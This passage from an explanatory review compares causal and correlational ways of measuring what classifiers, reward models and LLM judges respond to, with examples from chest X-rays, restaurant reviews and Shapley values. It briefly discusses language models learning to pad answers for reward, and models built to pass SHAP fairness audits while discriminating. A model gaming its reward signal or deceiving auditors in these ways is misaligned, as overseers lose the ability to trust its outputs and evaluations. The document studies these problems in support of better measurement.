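| Sex | Race | 93.8% | 97.1% | 93.3% |

Averaging can hide this error. If editing sex raised every sick patient's disease score by 0.15 and lowered every healthy patient's by 0.15, the mean change would be zero in a sample with equal numbers of both. In a sample of only healthy patients, the mean change would be −0.15, and the classifier would appear to rely on sex.

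Even with soft labels, editing exaggerates the edited attribute. The AUC for race was 98.7% on images with edited race and 93.8% on real images, so a classifier's response to the edit may overstate its response to real differences. Edited images also differ from real ones in other ways. A sex predictor trained only on images with edited sex reached an AUC of 90.0% on real images, compared with 99.6% for one trained on real images.

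### Edits made with diffusion models

Most recent image editors are diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise from it step by step. They have an amplification problem of their own, which *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) traces to a common setting called guidance. At each step the model makes one prediction with the requested attributes (c) and one without them (u), and combines them as

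u + w × (c − u)

A weight w above 1 makes the request more visible, but it strengthens every attribute in the request, including those that should stay the same. The proposed remedy is to weight the edited and unedited attributes separately.

Written instructions don't solve the problem either. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) warns that a prompt contains no information about which attributes cause which, so the model relies on correlations in its training data. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) uses a causal model of the attributes, so editing age or gender also changes the attributes that depend on it. Such edits are suitable for measuring a total effect, but not the single-attribute effect.

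*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) compares two editors on celebrity portraits. When the task was to add facial hair to women, an existing method pasted it on, which left visible artefacts but changed the classifier's decision about 75% of the time. The new method tended to leave the face unchanged, because a woman with facial hair contradicts the correlations it had learned. When the task was to make a face male, the new method kept long hair, which some men in the dataset have, but removed makeup, so a classifier's response to that edit is partly a response to the change in makeup.

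In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) used a diffusion model to add diseases to normal chest X-rays, and had radiologists check 800 of the results. They ran four existing diagnostic models on each patient's original X-ray and on six versions, each with one added finding. In all four models, adding one finding changed the scores for all the others. In one model, scores for pneumonia or fluid in the lungs rose by 58 to 75 percentiles.

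Cooke and colleagues conclude that the models use one disease as a shortcut for another, but the evidence is weak for some pairs of findings because the editor often added a second finding. For most of the other findings, an enlarged heart appeared in 35–50% of the edited images, and for fluid in the lungs it appeared in 92%. Even a perfect diagnostic model would report more enlarged hearts in these images. The changes in hernia scores are better evidence because the radiologists seldom saw medically unrelated findings appear.

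Results on real X-rays also support the conclusion. When Cooke and colleagues trained a model on real and edited images together, its AUC improved by 3–19% on held-out images from two hospital collections and improved for five of six findings on images from elsewhere. However, each edit added a single finding, so the model learned to predict only one at a time and tended to miss a second.

### Changing what the model encodes

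Radiologists can confirm that an edit has added a hernia to an image, but they can't confirm that an edit has changed the patient's race, because experts can't see race in medical images even though networks can detect it. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) therefore varied how much information about an attribute the model encodes, instead of editing the images.

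Brown and colleagues gave a diagnostic network a second task, predicting the patient's age, and adjusted how strongly that task influenced the layers shared by both. A positive weight made the shared layers carry more information about age, and a negative weight made them discard it. They trained five models at each of 25 weights, for a total of 125 models per dataset. For each model, they recorded how accurately a simple predictor could read age from the shared layers and how much the model's error rates varied with age. If models that encode less age are consistently fairer, they infer that age serves as a shortcut. Because age is also a legitimate clue to many diseases, they call the use of an attribute a shortcut only if it affects fairness without considerably improving performance.

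In the table, a negative correlation means that models which encoded less age had more equal error rates.

| Diagnosis and training data | Age gap between patients with and without the condition | Rank correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original data | 3.1 years | −0.22 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, gap enlarged | 11.2 years | −0.67 | below 0.001 |
| Effusion, gap removed | about 0 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
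| Acne | 18.6 years | −0.18 | 0.075 |

The amount of information a model encoded about age did not reliably predict how unfair the model was. Among effusion models that encoded age about equally well, error rates varied by 1.6% per decade of age after training on the balanced data and by 47% after training on the data with the enlarged gap. A similar test on another set of X-rays showed that race served as a shortcut for diagnosing an enlarged heart.

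Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut does not explain the acne model's unequal performance, although age and acne are strongly correlated. They state this more firmly than their results support. A correlation of −0.18 is nearly as large as the −0.22 that they count as a shortcut, and the two fall on opposite sides of the usual significance threshold. The test also compares many models trained in different ways, so it shows whether a training procedure tends to produce a shortcut but doesn't measure the size of the effect in any one model.

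### Locating a shortcut by correlation

Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, introduce OSCAR, a method that tries to find where in an image a shortcut lies. OSCAR compares the tested model with two others, one trained for the same task on balanced data and one trained to predict the sensitive attribute, such as sex. For each model, it uses a standard technique to score how important each region of an image is, then ranks the regions by importance across the whole test set. It then calculates how closely the tested model's ranking matches the attribute model's, after removing what either ranking shares with the balanced model's.

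In one experiment, the tested model learned to recognise blond hair from 4,975 blond women, 4,975 men with other hair colours, 25 blond men and 25 non-blond women. The adjusted correlation was 0.85–0.97, depending on the network and on how the image was divided. It fell when the training data included more blond men and non-blond women. But the AUC of a probe that predicted gender from one network's activations hardly changed, from 0.982 for the most biased training set to 0.972 for the balanced one.

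A high correlation shows that two models attend to the same regions, though possibly for different reasons. Achara and colleagues call this correlational evidence, but they also intervened by reducing the influence of the regions that OSCAR had marked as shortcuts and increasing that of the regions relevant to the task. They then measured accuracy in the group where the model did worst. For blond hair, this accuracy rose from 20.8% to 74.8% in one network and from 17.2% to 38.0% in another. Moving the marked regions to random places left the first network at about 21%, so its improvement depended on where the regions were.

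On chest X-rays, with sex as the attribute and effusion as the diagnosis, the same intervention raised the worst group's accuracy from 25.9% to 30.3% in one network and lowered it from 34.6% to 33.4% in the other. The adjusted correlations had been high there too, at 0.76–0.92. Achara and colleagues suggest that signs of sex are spread across the whole X-ray and that effusions appear in different places. If so, no fixed set of regions would separate the shortcut from the disease.

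## Changing one attribute in a text, and what reward models reward

The most direct way to change one attribute of a text is to ask a person to rewrite it. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck et al., 2022) collected thousands of such edits, and its dataset became a standard test for methods that explain text classifiers.

### Reviews edited by people

They began with 2,299 restaurant reviews from the booking website OpenTable and chose four aspects of a visit: food, service, ambiance and noise. Crowdworkers received a review and a goal, such as making the service positive, and rewrote the review as it would have read if only that aspect had been different. If a review praised the lobster and the decor but complained about a rude waiter, one edit might make the waiter friendly and another might leave the waiter out. The originals and edits together came to 15,089 texts. Five people then labelled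 each aspect of each text as positive, negative or unmentioned, and five rated the whole text from one to five stars. In 99% of the edits, the majority label for the edited aspect matched the goal.

These pairs make it easy to measure an aspect's effect for a single review:

effect = classifier's output on the edited review − classifier's output on the original

Abraham and colleagues call this the individual causal concept effect. The classifier outputs a list of scores, one for each star rating, so the effect is also a list. The figures below, for a classifier based on BERT, show how much the predicted number of stars rises on average across reviews when an aspect changes from negative to positive.

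| Aspect | Ratings by people | Ratings by the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

The aspects have the same order in both columns, which Abraham and colleagues consider well aligned, but the classifier responded about 45% more strongly to service than people did. This may be because good service often accompanies good food, so praise for the waiter also helped to predict how much the reviewer liked the meal during training.

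The dataset is mainly for testing explanation methods. Each method estimates the effect for a review without seeing the edited version, and its error is the distance between this estimate and the measured effect. As a simple baseline, Abraham and colleagues randomly picked another original review with the labels that the edited review would have. For example, to estimate how a friendly waiter would change the classifier's output on the lobster review, the baseline takes another review that praises the food, decor and service and doesn't mention noise. It then subtracts the classifier's output on the lobster review from its output on the other review.

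This baseline did better than most of the explanation methods, including TCAV and the plain association. Only a regression on the aspect labels and a method that removes an aspect from the classifier's internal activations matched it on any of the three distance measures.

Matching reviews by their labels removes some of the confounding in the plain association. If good service usually comes with good food, the association for service includes some of the effect of the food. Comparing reviews with the same food label avoids this.

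The matching baseline has another advantage over the association in this test, which would remain even if the aspects were uncorrelated. The association is the same number for every review, but the effect of changing an aspect depends on the rest of the review. For example, making the waiter friendlier can add little to the rating of a review that is already very positive.

### Better matches and machine-written edits

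Two reviews with the same four labels can still differ in length, style and how strongly they praise the food. *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) compares several ways to get closer to the human edits. The table shows each method's error on the same restaurant reviews, averaged over five sentiment models and three distance measures.

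| Text compared with the original | One text | Average of ten texts |
|---|---|---|
| Random review with the new value of the aspect | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Random review that also agrees on the other aspects | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Closest review, according to a model trained for matching | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Rewrite by ChatGPT, given three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Rewrite by a small model trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |

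Averaging over ten random reviews gave a lower error (0.54) than matching a single review on all the labels (0.58), so much of the error from a single match comes from chance differences between the two reviews rather than confounding. Rewrites do much better because they keep most of the original text. The small model's lead over ChatGPT may be partly due to the test, which treats human edits as the truth and so favours a model that imitates the editors.

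Matching is still useful when rewriting is too slow or expensive, since Gat and colleagues report that it can be up to 1,000 times faster. They used ChatGPT's rewrites to train their matching model to represent a review and its rewrites as similar, and reviews that differ in the wrong aspect as dissimilar.

They also prove a theorem about whether explanation methods rank effects correctly. They call a method order-faithful if, whenever it estimates a larger effect for one change than for another, the first change's true effect is also larger. They show how to construct, for any method that uses only observed data, a case where an unrecorded confounder makes the ranking wrong. According to the theorem, explanations from approximate counterfactuals are always order-faithful, but the proof assumes that the rewrites give the same average prediction as true counterfactuals. A rewriter that systematically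 makes other changes to the text can violate this assumption.

Automatic rewriting was still poor when Feder, Oved and colleagues wrote *CausaLM* (2021), so they changed the model's representation of the text instead of rewriting the text. In their example, a classifier predicts the sentiment of news articles, and its output correlates with mentions of a politician. The correlation can't show whether the classifier responds to the politician or to the adjectives journalists use in articles about the politician. CausaLM trains a second copy of the language model to lose information about the politician and keep information about the adjectives. The estimated effect is the difference between the predictions from the two copies. This is an early form of concept erasure, and it can only estimate the effect of removing an attribute. On the restaurant reviews, CausaLM did worse than the simple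 matching baseline, although the baseline had more information (the predicted aspect labels and the direction of the change).

### Rewriting twice

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, the reward, that rates how good the answer is. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. They then train a language model to produce answers with high rewards. If the reward model gives higher rewards to answers with an irrelevant attribute, the language model may learn to produce that attribute.

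Reber and colleagues developed RATE to measure which attributes a reward model responds to. They call the association between an attribute and the reward the naive estimator. One improvement is to have a language model rewrite each answer so that only the attribute changes, then compare the rewards before and after. They used GPT-4o for the rewrites and told it to change nothing else, but it nearly always corrected typos too.

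One of their examples is a film review that starts with a vowel and is full of typos. Its reward is −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrites it to start with a consonant, it also removes the typos, and the reward rises to −5.6. Someone comparing only these two versions would conclude that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by 2.0 points, when the typos cause the difference. RATE has GPT-4o rewrite the rewrite so that it starts with a vowel again. This third version has no typos either, and its reward is also −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of 0.

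To see when this works, let Z be everything that the rewriter leaves alone, such as the topic, and let E be everything that it may change by accident, such as typos. Suppose the reward is a sum, g(A, Z) + h(E). For an answer that has the attribute, the two comparisons are

original − rewrite = g(1, Z) − g(0, Z) + h(E in the original) − h(E in the rewrite)

second rewrite − first rewrite = g(1, Z) − g(0, Z) + h(E in the second) − h(E in the first)

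In both lines, g(1, Z) − g(0, Z) is the effect we want. The last two terms cancel in the second line if both rewrites have equally few typos on average, but they don't cancel in the first line, because the original has more typos than the rewrite.

For answers that lack the attribute, the original's reward is subtracted from the rewrite's instead of the reverse, so the error from a single rewrite changes sign. If correcting typos adds 2.0 to every reward, the measured effect is 2.0 too low for answers with the attribute and 2.0 too high for those without it. In a dataset with equal numbers of both, the overall average is correct even though the average for each group is wrong. If only the answers with the attribute have typos, the overall average is 1.0 too low. A single rewrite can therefore reintroduce the confounding that rewriting was supposed to remove.

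### When the errors do not cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that double rewriting gives unbiased estimates under two assumptions. They present the proof as evidence that the method can work, and don't claim that the assumptions always hold.

RATE assumes that the accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. Correcting typos satisfies this assumption if GPT-4o does it in every rewrite. A sample from the RATE paper's data probably violates it. An answer listed what a degree in criminal justice enables people to do, and its reward was 0.107. To make it negative, GPT-4o changed "able" to "unable", and the reward fell to 0.039. The second rewrite restored the positive meaning, and the reward rose to 0.109. RATE counts the whole 0.070 difference between the two rewrites as an effect of sentiment. But the negative version was presumably also false, and a reward model should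 penalise false answers. Since the second rewrite makes the answer true again, comparing the two rewrites doesn't remove the effect of the falsehood.

The other assumption, additivity, is that the accidental changes affect the reward by the same amount whatever else is in the answer. Suppose the rewriter puts every answer into bullet points. Suppose also that a reward model gives long answers 0.5 more than short ones if both have bullet points, but only 0.1 more if both are plain paragraphs. If the original answers are all plain paragraphs, the effect of length on them is 0.1, but RATE's estimate is 0.5, which is correct only for bulleted answers.

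Some answers have neither form of the attribute. For example, one answer in Reber and colleagues' data asked whether the user wanted to fold clothes to the same size or into perfect squares, which is neither positive nor negative. After two rewrites, it asked whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". The researchers read samples to find such cases, and use only datasets in which the attribute is consistently well defined.

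### Tests with planted correlations

To test RATE, Reber and colleagues needed cases where they knew the true effect. In one experiment, they added typos to film reviews that start with a vowel and left the other reviews alone. A review's first letter should not affect the score from a sensible reward model, so the true effect of starting with a vowel should be close to zero. As they added more typos, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative, while RATE stayed near zero.

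In another experiment, they replaced the reward model with a classifier that scores how positive a film review is. Its output should hardly depend on length. They created eleven datasets by sampling reviews so that length and sentiment were unrelated in the first dataset and perfectly correlated in the last. The naive estimate of the effect of length rose with the correlation. The estimates from both rewriting methods stayed near zero, though the single-rewrite estimate drifted slightly downwards. Rewriting creates the short positive reviews that statistical adjustment would have lacked in the last dataset, where every positive review was long and every negative one was short.

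They also varied the correlation between helpfulness and complexity in a set of answers to user requests. Helpfulness should raise the reward by the same amount in every version of the dataset. The naive estimate again rose with the correlation, while RATE's estimate changed much less.

The typo experiment is a favourable test for RATE because GPT-4o corrects typos whichever direction it rewrites in, which satisfies the first assumption almost by design. The experiment is good evidence that RATE corrects for a rewriter's constant habits, but it gives little information about habits that depend on the direction of the rewrite.

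Reber and colleagues then applied both estimators to leading public reward models of 2024. Because of confounding, the naive estimator gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller effects for sentiment.

### Do reward models favour length?

Researchers have often reported that reward models favour long answers. Reber and colleagues suggest that this length bias may be mainly an artefact of comparing natural answers, since longer answers may also be more thorough. One reward model they tested, from NCSOFT, was designed to reduce several biases, including this one. RATE estimates showed that its length bias had fallen less than the naive comparison suggested, and that it may have started to penalise complexity.

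Reward still correlates with length. On RewardBench 2, a set of test questions with answers of varying quality, *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.27, 0.30 and 0.37 for three reward models. A model that rewards only correctness and completeness could produce correlations like these if the better answers in the test are longer.

Controlled edits still show a preference, but a weaker one. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used RATE's double rewrites to test four reward models and three general-purpose language models as evaluators, on pairs of answers that differed in length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user or vagueness. People judged the same pairs. The models preferred the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs, where indifference would give 50%, and the answer with a list in 89.5%. These figures measure how often a model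 preferred the edited answer, not how much more reward it gave, so a tiny but consistent difference in reward would give 100%.

Whether a preference counts as a bias depends on what people prefer. The reward models largely shared people's preference for lists, disagreeing with them on only about 15% of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half. They also disagreed substantially on length, which was one of the two attributes where the language-model evaluators differed most from people.

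The effect of added length on reward probably depends heavily on what is added. In one of Bharadwaj and colleagues' examples, the short answer says that regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long version also recommends at least 30 minutes a day of activities such as jogging, and mentions cortisol, a stress hormone. These additions include new facts and some jargon, so a preference for the long version isn't necessarily a preference for length. An edit that only repeated the original points might well lower the reward. As with helpfulness, it is safer to report the effect of each kind of lengthening separately.

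The claim that reward models favour length combines a well-supported correlation with a smaller and less certain causal effect. Some researchers use the correlation to measure the effect. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) plots the average reward of answers to mathematical problems by length, and interprets the slope as the reward model's sensitivity to length. But problems that need long solutions may also be harder, and their answers may differ in quality, so the slope may not reflect the effect of length alone.

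The correlation still matters when people use a reward model to select answers. Suppose a developer generates 16 answers to each question and keeps the one with the highest reward. If better answers tend to be longer, the chosen answers will be longer than average, even if length itself has no effect on the reward. Longer chosen answers are therefore not proof of a length bias. But when a language model can learn to pad its answers, padding will increase its reward only if the reward model responds to the padding itself, so the causal effect is the relevant measure of whether training rewards padding. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how a reward model's effects carry over to the language model trained with it.

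### Training on rewritten answers

Rewrites can reveal what a reward model relies on and also help to change it. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) propose a training method called Crome, which adds two kinds of pairs to the usual preference data.

To make the first kind, a language model lists the attributes that should determine an answer's quality, such as factual accuracy and relevance, then rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one of them. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. For the second kind, Crome pairs two answers to one question with an unrelated question. Neither answers the new question, so the correct result is a tie, whatever their length or style. This training doesn't require a list of the irrelevant attributes in advance.

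Let Δ be the difference between the two rewards. The reward model's probability of preferring the first answer is σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)). For an ordinary pair with the better answer first, the training loss is −log σ(Δ), which falls as Δ grows. For a tie it is

−½ [ log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ) ]

This is smallest, at about 0.69, when the two rewards are equal. It rises to about 1.13 when they differ by 2.

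Srivastava and colleagues trained models on the same preference dataset, UltraFeedback, with and without the added pairs. They used RewardBench, an earlier test of whether reward models pick the better answer. One version based on Gemma 2 9B scored 81.2% with ordinary training, 82.5% with a rival method and 87.8% with Crome. Most of the gain over the rival came from questions about safety and reasoning. On a few harder chat questions, some models scored up to 3.3 points lower with Crome than with the rival method. Srivastava and colleagues also tested the models on answers altered by paraphrasing, odd punctuation or irrelevant text, and the Gemma model trained with Crome did better than its rivals on 21 of 23 such alterations.

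Training with only the quality rewrites gave the smallest improvement, so the ties help. But these tests measure how often a model ranks answers correctly, not how much it still rewards length. Even with the ties, a reward model can learn to ignore length in off-topic answers while still rewarding it in on-topic ones.

Bharadwaj and colleagues kept the answer that people preferred and rewrote the rejected one to include the unwanted attribute, such as jargon. After further training on these pairs, the reward model's average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. However, it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, which they attribute to overcorrection. In the added pairs, the attribute appears only in the rejected answer, which creates an opposite correlation that a reward model can also learn as a shortcut. *RewardExplainer* (2026) first trains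 a model to suggest which attributes a reward model relies on, then uses the same kind of pairs, so it may run the same risk.

### Language models as judges

Developers also use general-purpose language models as judges, which score answers or choose the better of two. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) defines a judge's bias as a systematic change in score when an answer is edited without changing its content. Bias in this sense is a causal effect, but many of the published figures for it are associations.

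Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four language models summarise 200 science articles and four judges compare the summaries. The longer summary won about 74% of the decided comparisons. When the researchers made every summary about a tenth of the article's length, that share fell to 57%. They interpret the drop as the removal of a bias towards wordiness. But a longer summary can also cover more of the article, so a judge that rewarded only coverage could show a similar drop. To separate the two explanations, one would have to lengthen a summary without adding content.

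*Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias in 21 judges. The largest bias was 0.010 on the paper's scale, for GPT-4o-mini, which was also a judge in the study of summaries. The paper warns against generalising, because it used one kind of comparison and one measure of the bias. Other biases are easier to demonstrate in recent judges. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) edited twelve kinds of irrelevant attribute into answers and found that even strong models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, remained highly susceptible to several of them.

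The order of two answers is one of the few attributes that an experimenter can change without altering anything else, by swapping them. When Zarei and colleagues did this and allowed no ties, the judges chose the same position both times in 24% to 53% of pairs, and so changed which summary they preferred. The favoured position was usually the one next to the article. Because the two summaries were word for word the same in both orders, only their order or some randomness in the judges' answers can explain the change.

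Judges may also favour their own work. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, measured this in both ways. Ten language models each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from a list of 200. The same models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made them. The ingredients were sentences that other people had written, so a judge couldn't recognise its own writing style.

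Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. The largest gap was 1.09 points, for Kimi K2.6, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. After Chae and colleagues accounted for how good each model's selections were and how strict each judge was, the average advantage was 0.003 points. This excludes two judges whose scores varied too little to be useful, with at least 81% of their ratings on every criterion falling on two adjacent scores. With those two included, the simplest version of the analysis showed an advantage of 0.18, but a version that let the advantage differ between judges found no statistically significant advantage. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from earlier experiments and attributes an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty about the answers.

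Chae and colleagues then told each judge that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of another language model, whether or not this was true. The average scores were as follows.

| True source | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the score by about 0.4 points, and the true source made almost no difference. The experiment has the same design as swapping the names on job applications. The judges had shown little sign of favouring their own work when they judged blind, but those scores couldn't measure the label's effect because the judges saw no labels.

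Combining several judges doesn't solve the problem if they share a bias. Shin and Sala (2026) prove this for a simple case in *VoirDire*. Suppose each judge's score is a weighted sum of an answer's quality and its polish, which are independent and follow the same normal distribution. Swapping the names "quality" and "polish" doesn't change the distribution of scores, so even unlimited scores aren't enough to determine which of the two the judges agree about.

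Paired edits can separate a judge's response to polish from its response to quality. If an edit changes only the polish, the difference between the two scores shows how strongly the judge responds to polish. Shin and Sala use these differences to correct the scores and to give less weight to the judges that respond most. With panels of small open models, their method was the most accurate of those they compared on 11 of 12 datasets. On Yelp reviews, its average error was 0.51 stars, compared with 0.69 for the best rival. The correction depends on edits that change only the intended attribute. If a rewrite meant to shorten an answer also drops a useful fact, the method treats the judges' response to the missing fact as bias and corrects for it.

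## Feature attribution: explaining the model or explaining the data

Many classifiers take a table of numbers as input instead of an image or a text. A lender's model, for example, may take an applicant's income, age and number of bank accounts. Each of these numbers is a feature, and anyone with access to the model can change one and leave the rest alone, so off-target changes are not a problem. But when features are correlated, a feature's association with the model's output still differs from its effect on that output. Researchers disagree about which of the two Shapley values, a popular way to explain individual predictions, should be based on.

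### Dividing a prediction among the features

Shapley values come from a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley on how to divide a payout fairly among the players of a cooperative game. When Shapley values are used to explain a prediction, the features are the players, and the payout is the model's output for one input minus its average output.

Let v(S) be the expected output when only the features in the set S are known. The calculation starts with no features known, reveals them one at a time, and records how much v changes at each step. A feature's contribution can depend on which features came before it, so its Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders. With two features there are two orders, and the value of the first feature is

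φ₁ = ½ [ v(x1) − v(none) ] + ½ [ v(x1, x2) − v(x2) ]

The values of all the features add up to the payout.

A model cannot run with features missing, so the analyst has to fill them in. Conditional Shapley values fill them in from the distribution that they have among natural examples with the known values. Interventional Shapley values draw them from the whole dataset, regardless of the known values:

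conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

interventional: v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

Suppose a model computes f = x1. The features x1 and x2 each follow a standard normal distribution, and their correlation is 0.8. An analyst wants to explain the model's output for the input (1, 1).

| Known features | Conditional v | Interventional v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 0.8 | 0 |
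| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two columns differ only when x2 alone is known. Among natural examples with x2 = 1, the mean of x1 is 0.8. If someone sets x2 to 1 by hand, the mean of x1 is still 0. The conditional Shapley values are therefore

φ₁ = ½ (1 − 0) + ½ (1 − 0.8) = 0.6

φ₂ = ½ (0.8 − 0) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0.4

and the interventional values are

φ₁ = ½ (1 − 0) + ½ (1 − 0) = 1

φ₂ = ½ (0 − 0) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0

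The conditional method gives x2 40% of the credit, although the model does not use it. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, derives a general formula for linear models with two such features. If the model is f = b·x1 and the correlation is ρ, the unused feature gets ½ρ·b·x2. With b = 1 and ρ = 0.8, for the input (1, −1), x2 gets −0.4 and x1 gets 1.4, which is more than the model's output of 1.

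### The case for intervention

SHAP is the software that made Shapley values popular in machine learning. Its creators, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, defined the values conditionally in 2017, but conditional distributions are hard to estimate, so they assumed that the features were independent. In practice, this meant that SHAP originally computed interventional values instead. Other researchers then tried to approximate the conditional values more closely. Janzing and colleagues argue that this was a mistake because the interventional values were the right ones to compute.

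They distinguish the properties of a person or object from the numbers entered into the model. Age may affect a person's income, but changing the age entered into a program does not change the income entered. An analyst can therefore compute interventional values without knowing how the features influence one another in the world.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, state a dummy axiom, which requires that a feature get zero credit if changing it never changes the model's output, whatever values the other features take. Interventional values satisfy this axiom, but conditional values do not. Shapley's original theory also has a dummy axiom, but it applies to v, not the model. In the example, knowing x2 raises the conditional v from 0 to 0.8, so x2 is not a dummy in Shapley's sense even though the model does not use it.

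Sundararajan and Najmi demonstrate the problem with data on 442 diabetes patients. Their linear model used only three of ten features, but the conditional values for the other seven were also nonzero. They warn that in a fairness audit, this could lead someone to believe that a model responds to a feature its developers had excluded.

They computed these values by averaging over the training examples that matched the patient on the known features. If no other patient has exactly the same value of any feature, one known feature identifies the patient. Whichever feature comes first then gets all the credit, and because each comes first in a tenth of the orders, all ten get the same value. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data caused this. Averaging over similar patients instead of identical ones avoids the problem, but the results then depend on how similar the patients have to be.

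Rozenfeld objects that conditional values treat correlation as causation, in both directions at once. If x1 influences x2, a method that always reveals causes before their effects would give x1 a value of 1 and x2 a value of 0. If x2 influences x1 instead, the same method would give x1 0.2 and x2 0.8. The conditional values, 0.6 for x1 and 0.4 for x2, are the averages of these two results. This is a good objection to reading the values as effects, but a weaker one to reading them as a measure of how much each feature helps to predict the model's output.

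### The case for realistic inputs

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) adopt the second reading in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*. They want v(S) to be the best guess at the model's output given only the features in S. If "best" means smallest mean squared error, this is the conditional expectation. They warn that assuming the features are independent "may give very wrong explanations", even for a linear model.

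Both sides have run experiments, but these cannot settle the dispute because each side judged accuracy by the definition it prefers. Aas and colleagues counted an estimate as accurate if it was close to the true conditional value. Janzing and colleagues used linear models and took a feature's correct contribution to be its coefficient multiplied by the feature's distance from its mean, which equals its interventional value.

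Another argument for conditional values is that interventional ones require running the model on unrealistic inputs. Rozenfeld, who favours intervention, gives the example of a model that reads a person's age and whether they have a driving licence. Filling in these features independently produces ten-year-olds with licences. Frye and colleagues, in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020), want explanations to depend only on how the model behaves on realistic data. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), add the case of a feature calculated from others, such as x3 = x1 × x2. Drawing x3 independently almost always breaks the equation, so nearly every input used in the calculation is impossible.

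A dishonest developer can exploit this. Kumar and colleagues describe an attack on SHAP's interventional method in which Slack and colleagues (2020) built models that discriminated on realistic inputs but behaved differently on the unrealistic combinations that SHAP uses. According to *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023), the resulting Shapley values could give race no credit even if the model's decisions about real people depended only on race. This attack would not work on exact conditional values, because they are calculated using only realistic inputs.

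Taufiq and colleagues propose a compromise that sets the known features by intervention, draws the others independently, and discards any combination outside a chosen region of realistic inputs. This protects against the attack, and they report that its results are much less sensitive to correlations than those of earlier methods restricted to realistic data. But it cannot separate features that always agree. If x1 and x2 are always equal, the method discards every input where they differ, so x2 gets half the credit for f = x1, as it does under the conditional method.

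*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) changes the axiom instead. In its version, a feature must get zero credit only if neither the model nor the distribution of the data depends on it. To satisfy this, the method multiplies the model's output by the probability density of the input, so unrealistic inputs count for little. Taufiq and colleagues object that the method explains the product rather than the model. They give the example f = exp(x1²/2), where x1 and x2 are independent and normally distributed. The density contains the factor exp(−x1²/2), which cancels the model's output, so the product depends only on x2. The method therefore gives x1 no credit, although x1 is the only feature the model uses.

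### Credit for features the model does not read

Suppose a lender's model does not read race but does read the applicant's neighbourhood, which is closely correlated with race. Interventional values give race no credit, while conditional values give it some, because knowing an applicant's race helps to predict the model's output. Kumar and colleagues call the question of whether race should get credit the indirect influence debate. Some researchers want an explanation to credit race because this can reveal that neighbourhood serves as a proxy for it, as in the historical practice of redlining. Others consider it paradoxical to credit something that the model never reads.

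An auditor can use a conditional value to detect a possible proxy, but not to identify the proxy or judge whether using it is justified. In the worked example, x2 gets 0.4 whether x1 is the applicant's neighbourhood or their record of repaying loans, provided that the correlation with race is the same. To identify the proxy, the auditor also needs to know which features the model responds to, and interventional values show this.

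Conditional values also depend on which unused features the analyst decides to include. Kumar and colleagues prove that adding a copy of an existing feature can change the credit of every feature. Suppose the analyst adds x3, an exact copy of x2, to the worked example. With three features, x1 comes first in a third of the orders and contributes 1. In the other two-thirds, x2 or x3 has already come, and x1 contributes only 0.2:

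φ₁ = ⅓ × 1 + ⅔ × 0.2 ≈ 0.47

The other two, which the model ignores, get about 0.27 each, so together they now have more credit than x1, the only feature the model uses. With nine copies of x2 instead of two, x1 would get only 0.28. The interventional value of x1 is 1 in every case. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same model could therefore reach different results, depending on whether the auditors list a redundant feature.

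The choice between conditional and interventional values has been called a catch-22, because conditional values require detailed modelling of how the features are related, and interventional values depend on outputs for inputs that the model was never trained on. Calculating conditional values exactly requires a conditional distribution for every subset of the features, and 20 features have more than a million subsets.

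### Choosing by purpose

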